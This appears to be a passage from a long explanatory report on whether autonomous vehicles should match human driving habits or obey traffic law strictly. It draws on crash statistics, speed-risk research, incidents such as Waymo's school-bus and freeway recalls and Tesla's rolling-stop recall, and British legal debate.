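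In other kinds of crash, AVs were stationary much more often than human-driven vehicles. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of AVs had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. Where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. It isn't clear from the records whether the AVs stopped when a driver swung towards them, which may make a collision milder, or stopped where no driver expected them to.

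Teoh and colleagues also judged who mainly caused each crash. Of the 53 rear-end crashes that might have warranted a police report, AVs struck another vehicle in three but were definitely or possibly the main contributor in seven. So the AV may have been the main contributor in at least four (8%) of the 50 crashes in which it wasn't the striking vehicle. This is the best evidence in these records for the rear-end argument. However, the companies wrote the reports, and their wording may favour the AV. When Jang had a language model read such reports, it identified the AV as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

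Caution may also prevent worse crashes than it causes. Teoh and colleagues judged that 72% of T-bone crashes involving AVs might have warranted a police report, compared with 20% of front-to-rear crashes. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for AVs as for human drivers. An AV that waits for a longer gap before turning might have a few more minor rear-end crashes but fewer side impacts. However, better sensing could produce the same pattern, even in an AV that accepted gaps as short as local drivers do.

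Several other differences between the fleets and the benchmark have nothing to do with style:

- **Attention.** The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.
- **Roads and speed.** Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes in the insurance institute's study and 8% of the human ones. Waymo's weighting by area reduces this problem but can't remove it.
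- **Empty cars.** Nobody was inside about half of the Waymo cars in that study's crashes, so a collision had fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often AV and human crashes cause injury. It can't explain everything, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys.
- **Crashes without contact.** If a driver brakes for a halted AV and a third car hits that driver, Waymo's comparison omits the crash, because nothing touched the AV. Police data omit such vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses one way in which unexpected stops could hurt people.

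Insurance claims have a similar limit. Waymo reports that a study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million driverless miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. These were claims by third parties against the vehicle's insurer, so they are good evidence of how seldom the AV is liable but show much less about how often it gets hit when somebody else is liable.

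AVs don't all drive the same way, either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the early driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often over about 750,000 miles. Neither fleet had drivers who could be drunk or distracted by a phone, so eliminating those risks doesn't guarantee a low crash rate.

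### Before and after Waymo's change of style

When a company changes how its cars drive, the result is a natural experiment, because the sensors and the business stay much the same. Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025. If their earlier caution had been causing other drivers to hit them, the rate of rear-end crashes should have fallen relative to the benchmark.

Waymo's releases give running totals, so the table subtracts the totals in the December 2025 release from those in the June 2026 release to isolate the period between them. Each pair gives Waymo's crashes, followed by the number expected of human drivers.

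| | To December 2025 | To June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 271.3 million | 100.6 million |
| All injury crashes | 122 / 666 | 183 / 1,024 | 61 / 358 |
| Reduction | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 57 / 102 | 88 / 169 | 31 / 67 |
| Reduction | 44% | 48% | 54% |
| Front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployed | 21 / 35 | 34 / 57 | 13 / 22 |
| Reduction | 41% | 41% | 41% |

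Rear-end injury crashes fell from 56% of the expected number to 46%, as supporters of adaptation would predict. But the counts, 57 and 31, are so small that, allowing for chance alone, the true change could be anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of more than a quarter. The airbag figures did not change. More assertive driving did not visibly raise the overall injury rate either, and an intermediate release, Waymo (2026), gives the same 82% reduction up to the end of March.

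The comparison has more serious problems than chance:

- **The earlier period isn't really "before".** Waymo had driven only about 50 million of its driverless miles by the end of 2024. The other 121 million miles in the first column date from 2025, while the style was changing. Any effect of the change is therefore partly in both periods.
- **The cities changed.** The June figures include 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which the December total leaves out, and some of those miles may date from 2025.
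- **The streets changed.** In the San Francisco area, Waymo's benchmark was 7.47 injury crashes per million miles up to December. The published totals imply about 5.3 for the miles added since, so the cars were probably driving in calmer places. A revision of the benchmark could have the same effect.
- **Everything else in the software changed too.** Engineers improve sensing and prediction between releases, and other drivers get used to the cars.
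- **Recent crashes may be incomplete.** A company can learn of an injury weeks after the crash and correct its report.

In June 2025, the federal regulator also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. This would distort a comparison of all reported crashes, but it should matter little here because companies must still report every alleged injury.

A cleaner test would compare 2024 with the first half of 2026 on the same streets, counting only crashes in which another vehicle hit the AV. Outside researchers could attempt this comparison, because Waymo's downloadable files list individual crashes and earlier releases give the mileage. Until someone does, the change in driving style provides no good evidence that assertive driving prevents rear-end crashes, and no sign that it causes more injuries.

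### Solomon's curve

The argument for matching the speed of traffic is much older than AVs. In 1964 David Solomon, of the US Bureau of Public Roads, published *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*. Solomon took the speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers from crash records and compared them with the speeds of 290,000 drivers observed on 600 miles of highway. Drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile. The crash rate rose steeply above and below that speed in a U-shaped curve, and very slow drivers had rates at least as high as very fast ones.

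A car moving at a different speed from the traffic around it is plausibly more likely to crash, because it passes or is passed by more vehicles and each pass could lead to a collision. With ten cars per kilometre in the neighbouring lane, a driver going 15 km/h slower than those cars gets passed 150 times an hour, and one going 5 km/h slower gets passed 50 times. After comparing American states, the economist Charles Lave argued in 1985 that the spread of speeds on a road explained its death rate better than the average speed did, a view that people often shorten to "variance kills".

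Critics soon found problems with the slow half of the U. Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic but relied on estimates by drivers, witnesses and police for the speeds of crashed cars. In 1970 White and Nelson showed that errors in such estimates can create a U where none exists. Suppose 98,000 cars travel near the average speed, 1,000 far below it and 1,000 far above, and that 1% of each group crashes. The middle group then has 980 crashes and the other two have ten each. If the police misjudge the speeds of 50 of the 980 and record 25 as slow and 25 as fast, the slow group seems to have 35 crashes instead of ten, which makes its crash rate look 3.5 times as high as it is.

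Many of the slow cars were also turning or had slowed for a junction. Someone waiting to turn off a highway is at risk from the traffic behind, but people who choose to cruise slowly don't necessarily run the same risk. The Research Triangle Institute measured speeds in Indiana with sensors in the road, and when it excluded turning vehicles, most of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

Lave's comparison of states has a different weakness, which the transportation engineer Gary Davis described in 2002 as an ecological fallacy. A road with a wide spread of speeds can have more crashes even if driving at a different speed from others puts nobody at risk. The Adelaide study by Kloeden and colleagues (1997) helps illustrate this with realistic numbers. They reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit and compared them with the speeds of cars that passed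 the same places at similar times. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and slower cars had no detectable extra risk.

Two hypothetical roads both have an average speed of 60 km/h. On the first, everyone drives at 60 and has a crash risk of 1. On the second, half drive at 50 with a risk of 1 and half drive at 70 with a risk of 4, for an average of 2.5. The second road has two and a half times as many crashes because half its drivers go faster, though the wider spread of speeds could seem to be the cause. If the slower drivers sped up to 70, the spread would disappear and the average risk would rise to 4.

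The Adelaide study had only about 150 crashed cars, and reconstructing their speeds involves error. But it addresses Solomon's main problems by comparing the speed at which each car was travelling freely before the crash with the speed of traffic at the same spot, so it is better evidence about city streets than Solomon's 1964 curve. Large differences in speed may still matter on freeways, where cars pass each other constantly and pedestrians are rare.

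### What 10 km/h more does

Speed affects how bad a crash is as well as how likely it is. Suppose a child runs into the road ahead of two cars travelling side by side, one at 50 km/h and the other at 60. Each driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate.

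| | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 13.9 m | 16.7 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 19.8 m |
| Total | 27.7 m | 36.5 m |

If the child is 27.7 metres away, the slower car stops just in time. The faster car has braked for only 11 metres when it reaches the child, so it hits the child at √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 11), or about 11 m/s (40 km/h). In a 2013 study of American crashes for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 37 km/h, 25% at 51 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

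The relationship is similar for whole roads. In the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's "power model", the number of fatal crashes changes with about the fourth power of average speed, so a 1% rise in speed brings about 4% more fatal crashes. Later estimates put the exponent lower on urban streets, but deaths there still rise proportionally faster than speed.

An AV may react faster than a person. With a reaction time of half a second, it would stop from 50 km/h in 20.7 metres and from 60 km/h in 28.2 metres, and the second distance is almost the same as the human driver's from 50. Speeding would therefore remove most of the safety that the AV's faster reactions could provide, although a developer could argue that it would still be no more dangerous than a careful human who obeys the limit.

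### An AV among speeding drivers

On a city street where the limit is 50 km/h but traffic flows at 60, an AV that keeps to the limit will sometimes have a car close behind it. If that driver doesn't brake at all, the closing speed is 10 km/h, and if the cars weigh the same and move on together, each changes speed by only 5 km/h. An AV that matches the traffic avoids this risk but takes on a much worse one, which is hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h that it could have stopped for at 50. Driving slower than the traffic could still lead to a serious crash if another driver swerves around the AV. Even so, the evidence favours keeping to the limit on streets where people walk and cycle.

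Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and other drivers don't appear to rear-end them more often than they rear-end each other. Waymo can't show that obeying the limit caused its low injury rate, but its record makes it hard to argue that driving within the speed limit is dangerous in a city.

The evidence is less clear for freeways. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show what happens to an AV driving at 65 mph among drivers doing 80. The older studies suggest that such a car will be passed often, and a collision at freeway speed can push a car into other lanes even when the two vehicles' speeds differ only modestly. An AV can reduce the number of passes without speeding by staying out of the passing lane. It can also signal early, slow down gradually and join the freeway at the full legal speed, as drivers behind it would expect a considerate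 human to do.

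## Cases from deployed robotaxis and driver-assistance systems

Unlike crash totals, a single incident can sometimes show why a car rolled through a stop sign or stayed stopped at a dead traffic light, especially when the company had to explain it to a regulator. But incidents become public because somebody filmed them or the law required a report, and cases where a robotaxi handled the same situation well go unreported. The cases below therefore can't show how often AVs make these mistakes, whether people make them less often, or how companies compare. Most involve Waymo, which runs thousands of cars in cities where bystanders can easily film them, and all happened in the United States.

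### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to be very polite. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it would let the other car go first. In June 2025, SFist summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that this was changing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, took the Chronicle on a ride and described "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". That December, Bindley (2025) collected more accounts for the Wall Street Journal in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*.

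Waymo confirmed the change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. David Margines, the director of product management, told the Chronicle that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other humans on the road. Supporters of adaptation use "predictable" in the same sense. Margines also said that the new behaviour had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data, and Waymo's published injury figures can't establish whether it did.

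The new behaviours differ in how they relate to the law and to what other drivers do:

| What the car did | What the law requires | What drivers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Not crossing the line, but also not obstructing traffic | Go round the truck |
| Moved off when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk | Waiting a little longer | Move off early |
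| Set off from a four-way stop beside the car in the next lane, without waiting its turn | Going in order of arrival | Some do the same |
| Changed lanes without signalling | A signal, if it could affect another vehicle | Many don't bother |
| Changed lanes in a two-lane tunnel at the same moment as another Waymo | Depends on the lane markings | Stay in lane, according to the one witness |
| Made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign | No U-turn | Unknown at this spot |

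Waymo has openly defended only the first of these. Ludwick gave it as an example of conflicting road rules and said that the cars now go round the truck as a human would. In rulebook terms, Waymo ranks getting past the truck above staying behind the line. This benefits passengers. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but no longer does, although she finds they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a human driver would.

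The crosswalk example is a problem for Margines's argument. A Waymo began to accelerate just after Marc Schreiber, who was crossing the street, had passed its front end. Human drivers often do this, but he was "taken off guard" because he expected a Waymo to follow the law strictly. When a car starts to drive like everyone else, it may become less predictable, at least for a while, to people who have learned to expect something different from it.

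Assertive driving can also differ from how local people drive. Sophia Yen, who was behind the two Waymos in the tunnel, said she had never seen anyone change lanes there and compared the cars to aggressive New York taxi drivers. If she is right about the tunnel, the Waymos fitted in less well than slower cars would have.

Police Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner saw the U-turn in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, in September 2025, just after discussing how Waymos were starting to drive like people. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologised over its speaker and said the company would look into it. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. Bindley presents the U-turn as an example of Waymos bending the law. It may be one, but the car could also have failed to detect the sign, which would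 have nothing to do with its driving style. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents.

The evidence that Waymos make rolling "California stops" is weaker, because it comes only from one resident, Cossette Drossler, who was repeating what a friend had told her. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. They could still occasionally fail to, but the company would treat that as a fault. Drossler makes rolling stops herself when she thinks they are safe, and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when rolling through is safe.

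*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses. Others included double parking and blocking bike lanes, which taxi drivers also do while passengers get in and out. Waymo's fleet grew over the same period, so its cars may not be parking illegally more often per trip. The company says it pays the fines and is working to improve. The fines have averaged about $12,000 a week since January 2025, which is unlikely to influence where a company of Waymo's size lets its cars stop.

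### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them too early. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car started moving while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Topka, the director of its defects office, later asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the road while students were boarding and leaving buses, as a letter about the Austin violations had requested.

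The first known violation of this kind happened on 22 September 2025, in the middle of Waymo's change of style, so it is tempting to blame assertiveness. Waymo gave a different explanation when it recalled the software in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (A software recall works much like any other, except that the company usually fixes the cars by sending them an update.) The fault developed in four steps:

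1. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
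4. It then drove on to get out of the way.

The feature that caused the violations was therefore a form of courtesy. It made the car respond to what it predicted another driver wanted, and this took priority over the duty to stay stopped. This priority did no visible harm until engineers changed the predictions. Adding social behaviour to any AV carries the same risk, because a car that sets a rule aside to suit other people can do so wrongly when its software misjudges what they want. Waymo doesn't say whether its engineers changed the predictions to make the cars more assertive, so there could be an indirect link between assertiveness and the violations, but no evidence points to one.

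By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for the bus. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But NHTSA announced in November 2026 that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, and it began a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out why the violations had continued.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while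 the bus's stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. An AV that copied the traffic around it would have passed sooner than the Waymo did. The incident shows why a developer can't treat common behaviour as acceptable, especially when children are at risk, although one morning on one street doesn't establish what Austin's drivers usually do. It is also evidence against relying on human judgement to fill the gaps in a rule. A car that stayed stopped whenever its own sensors detected flashing lights would have obeyed the law, but it would also have waited unnecessarily whenever the sensors were wrong, which is presumably why Waymo had a person check.

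It is hard to say whether these violations were frequent. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations, which cover just over seven weeks, amount to one for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. A more useful measure would be how often Waymo's cars illegally passed the stopped school buses they encountered, compared with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include the numbers.

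### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla deliberately programmed a common violation into its cars. It did so in FSD Beta, a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system. The law required the car to stop completely at a stop sign, as it does any other car, but many drivers roll through if nobody is coming. Tesla's software could do the same at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* gives the conditions, all of which had to hold:

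- The driver had enabled the function in the software's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- It had a good enough view as it approached.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

According to Motor Authority, drivers enabled the function by choosing a profile called "Assertive" instead of "Average" or "Chill".

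This is close to the "safe and principled" rule-breaking that Iagnemma defended. Tesla listed the violations that qualified, so anyone could test the car against the list. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues" because the car went ahead only with a clear view and nobody around (Claims Journal, 2022).

NHTSA disagreed, and after meeting the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall almost 54,000 cars and disable the rolling-stop function. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla accepts that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

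Tesla's rolling-stop function saved very little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeds up again, both at 2 m/s², loses about 1.25 seconds compared with rolling through, plus however long it stands still. The function also added little danger from anything the car could detect, since a car at that speed that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops within two metres. The danger came from people the car failed to detect. Tesla's conditions for rolling through offered no protection against this, because the ones about cars, pedestrians and cyclists depended on the same detection. A full stop gives the sensors and the supervising driver more time to detect a cyclist, and it shows the cyclist that the car has stopped.

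The recall was also easy to carry out because the behaviour was a separate function that Tesla could switch off. A developer whose network had learned rolling stops from recordings of human drivers would have to retrain it or add a rule to override it. A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta for faults that again included incomplete stops. Fortune (2023) also lists driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits.

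Tesla still lets its customers choose how assertively the car drives. In October 2025 it added a speed profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry", the next profile down. Such profiles shift part of the choice between obeying the law and keeping up with traffic from the engineers to the driver, who is also legally responsible for supervising the car. Other road users have no say in which profile the driver picks.

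In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The agency had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story reprinted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing into oncoming lanes. Neither behavior is customary in any American city, so these failures are weak evidence on whether a car should follow local habits. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable risk.

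Speeding is different because it is customary almost everywhere. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to blame, exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and its evidence consists of three videos. The file lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, it would still matter whether the cars were keeping up with traffic or had missed the school-zone signs.

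### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. California law requires drivers to stop at a dead signal and go when it is safe. In practice they take turns, with some nodding and waving. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which matches both the law and the custom.

The cars nevertheless blocked traffic. Waymo (2026) explained why in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. At a dark signal, a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, then wait for an answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo had been returning some cars to the depot since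 about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5.55 pm it suspended service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The car then drove on by itself in more than 96% of these cases, so staff or others had to retrieve a car fewer than 64 times. Emergency workers moved two cars.

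The total overstates the problem at dark signals, because Waymo counts every long stop in the area, including those in ordinary congestion. The 96% figure describes only how the stops ended, so it doesn't show that they were harmless. A car that drives on after ten minutes has still blocked a lane. Waymo didn't say how long the stops lasted, although the commission had asked.

Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light, but it failed because hundreds of cars asked at once. Testing cars one encounter at a time will not reveal this kind of fault, which can arise with any kind of planner. Human drivers on the same streets did not need to ask, since a driver who has passed three dark signals can guess why the fourth is dark. Waymo staff can now give the cars similar knowledge by marking an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests.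 An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during 2026. The law forbids this and hardly any driver would do it on purpose, so neither side of the debate would defend it. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring and on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) for the autumn.

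| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, a car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
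| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated its software |
| 9 November | Three cars entered closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways; Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the three cars on 9 November drove in only days after an update meant to make such entries less likely. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that the problem had come back despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. At the end of November, Waymo still had no remedy except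 to keep its cars off freeways.

Waymo said that in the May incidents its cars sometimes didn't recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and drove between the cones to get away from them. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, where a reasonable aim also outranked a more important one. Both cases show that an AV needs a correct order of priorities however it is built, and that its developers may discover a mistake in the order only when an unusual scene puts two aims in conflict. Neither case shows that hand-written rankings are at fault, because Waymo doesn't say how its software represents these priorities.

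The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but a second car with the same software may well repeat the first car's mistake.

### Police officers in the road

In early November 2026 the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on slow down or weave across every lane so that nobody can pass. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video filmed by a passenger in the front row of cars. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, an officer swerved to close the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. According to Rivers, it also drove briefly on the shoulder.

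Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, takes the incident as evidence that driving is "a social behavior" as much as a matter of rules. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars despite being confused. This is a fair account of how people cope, but law and custom required the same thing here, since drivers have a legal duty to obey a police officer who is directing traffic. The Waymo followed neither because it didn't understand what the patrol cars were doing, so the incident doesn't show that it failed because it stuck to the rules.

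Either approach could have helped. An engineer could write a rule that the car must never overtake a patrol car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on. A planner that tracked the surrounding drivers might have detected that they had all stopped and that none was trying to pass. Following other drivers also works for manoeuvres that no engineer has anticipated, but on that street in Austin it would have led the car past the school bus.

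Waymo's second recall that month concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The car had understood the officer at first but lacked a safe way to behave once it could no longer see them. A fixed rule, such as staying stopped until the officer is visible again, would suit that situation well. Tsipursky proposes that manufacturers show regulators in advance what a car will do when an officer takes over from the traffic lights. That might have exposed the gap, but only if someone had asked what happens when the car loses sight of the officer.

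## Legal and ethical arguments about bending traffic rules

When Waymo let its cars cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, it decided in advance which traffic rule the cars could break. A human driver makes that decision in the moment and is personally responsible for it. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether a company may make such decisions and, if so, which ones.

Britain has debated in unusual detail whether AVs should bend traffic rules. In 2018 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reforms there, began a long review of the law on AVs. In their first consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), they asked whether an AV should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement (the sidewalk) or edge through a group of pedestrians.

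### When officials overlook a breach

The simplest argument for bending rules starts from how officials treat human drivers:

1. Police and prosecutors knowingly overlook some breaches of traffic law.
2. If they overlook a breach by a person, they should accept the same breach by an AV.
3. A company may therefore program its AVs to commit that breach.

British police and prosecutors do not act on every breach of traffic rules. Police guidelines advise a fixed penalty for speeding only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Prosecutors also have discretion. Driving on the pavement has been an offence in England since 1835, but the Law Commissions say that no prosecutor would bring a case against a driver who swerved onto an empty pavement to avoid a child.

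The second step is weaker, because officials overlook these two breaches for different reasons. They excuse the swerve because the driver did the right thing, but they let 34 mph pass for practical reasons. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), an analysis of consultation responses, records several explanations of these. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) wrote that the margin reflects the limited accuracy of speed-measuring equipment and a policy of concentrating on serious offences. Professor Phil Goodwin added that it allows for inaccurate old speedometers and brief human inattention, neither of which applies to an AV. The Crown Prosecution Service pointed out that the margin concerns enforcement and doesn't permit anyone to drive above the limit.

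Official tolerance therefore supports breaking a traffic rule only if officials would approve of it, not if they merely decline to pursue it. Rolling stops don't meet this standard, because although police ignore many of them, the federal regulator objected when Tesla programmed its cars to make them.

### When obedience does harm

Supporters of adaptation have a stronger argument when strictly obeying a rule would endanger someone. Traffic rules exist largely to keep people safe, so obeying a rule defeats its purpose if breaking it would have prevented a collision.

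In many such cases the law already contains an exception, so an AV that uses it breaks no rule. Britain's Road Traffic Act excuses driving on a footpath to save a life, and typical bus-lane orders let any vehicle enter for as long as it needs to avoid an accident. Other exceptions exist only in how people apply the law. English judges have been wary of a general defence of necessity because defendants could claim that almost any breach was the lesser evil.

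A company would face the same temptation. Amey, an infrastructure firm, gave the example of an AV overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. The AV might need to exceed the speed limit to finish overtaking in time, but it could usually brake and drop back instead. PACTS replied to such examples that engineers should program AVs to avoid these situations.

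Obstruction is a separate issue. A car programmed never to touch the kerb may delay an ambulance, and someone could die as a result, or it may only delay a line of commuters. The argument from harm applies much more easily to the ambulance than to the commuters.

A third argument is that a driver's general duty of care outranks specific rules. British drivers must obey signs and speed limits, but they must also not drive dangerously or carelessly. The commissions thought that failing to swerve for the child could count as dangerous or careless driving. Some developers disagreed, telling them that an AV that brakes and stays in its lane has followed every road rule, so its developer isn't liable. One person compared it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails, but the comparison is poor because an AV can steer. Under a 2018 United Nations resolution, automated driving systems should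 also "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users, which suggests that following the rules isn't always enough.

D'Amato and colleagues, from Ford and Stanford University, proposed a limit on this duty in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Under their proposal, an AV should normally follow traffic law. If someone else's mistake creates a conflict, the AV may depart from a rule to avoid a crash, but not if doing so breaches its duty of care to a third person.

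### One exception worked through

Suppose an AV is travelling at 30 mph when a child steps out 15 metres ahead. The AV takes half a second to respond, brakes at 7 m/s² and still hits the child at about 18 mph. There is oncoming traffic on its right, and the pavement on its left looks empty. The exceptional driving principles lead to roughly these steps:

1. Look for a lawful escape. Braking alone isn't enough, and the oncoming traffic rules out moving right.
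2. Identify whom the rule protects. The ban on driving on the pavement protects people who are walking there.
3. Check whether the swerve would endanger any of them. If the AV can see the whole pavement and every doorway that opens onto it, it may mount the kerb. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, it should brake and stay in its lane.

The last step is hard to apply when the danger to bystanders is uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody is behind the van. If the AV may not add any danger to bystanders, it must accept a near-certain injury to the child to avoid that tiny risk. Many careful drivers would swerve. If the AV owes bystanders only reasonable care, it may swerve too, but somebody has to decide how small the risk must be. One developer told the commissions that an AV should weigh the "costs" of each option, and that hitting a person would usually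 count far more than leaving the road. That approach also leaves the developer to choose how much each outcome counts.

Traffic law is the natural starting point for defining good driving, because it is public and made by accountable bodies. However, lawmakers expected the people reading it to use judgement. An engineer who codes an exception allowing an AV to swerve onto the pavement has to specify how much of the pavement the AV must see, how sure it must be that nobody is there and how fast it may hit the kerb. The Confederation of Passenger Transport suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h on the pavement in any circumstances, which would rule out the swerve altogether. Another respondent warned that the kerb could burst a tyre and send the car out of control.

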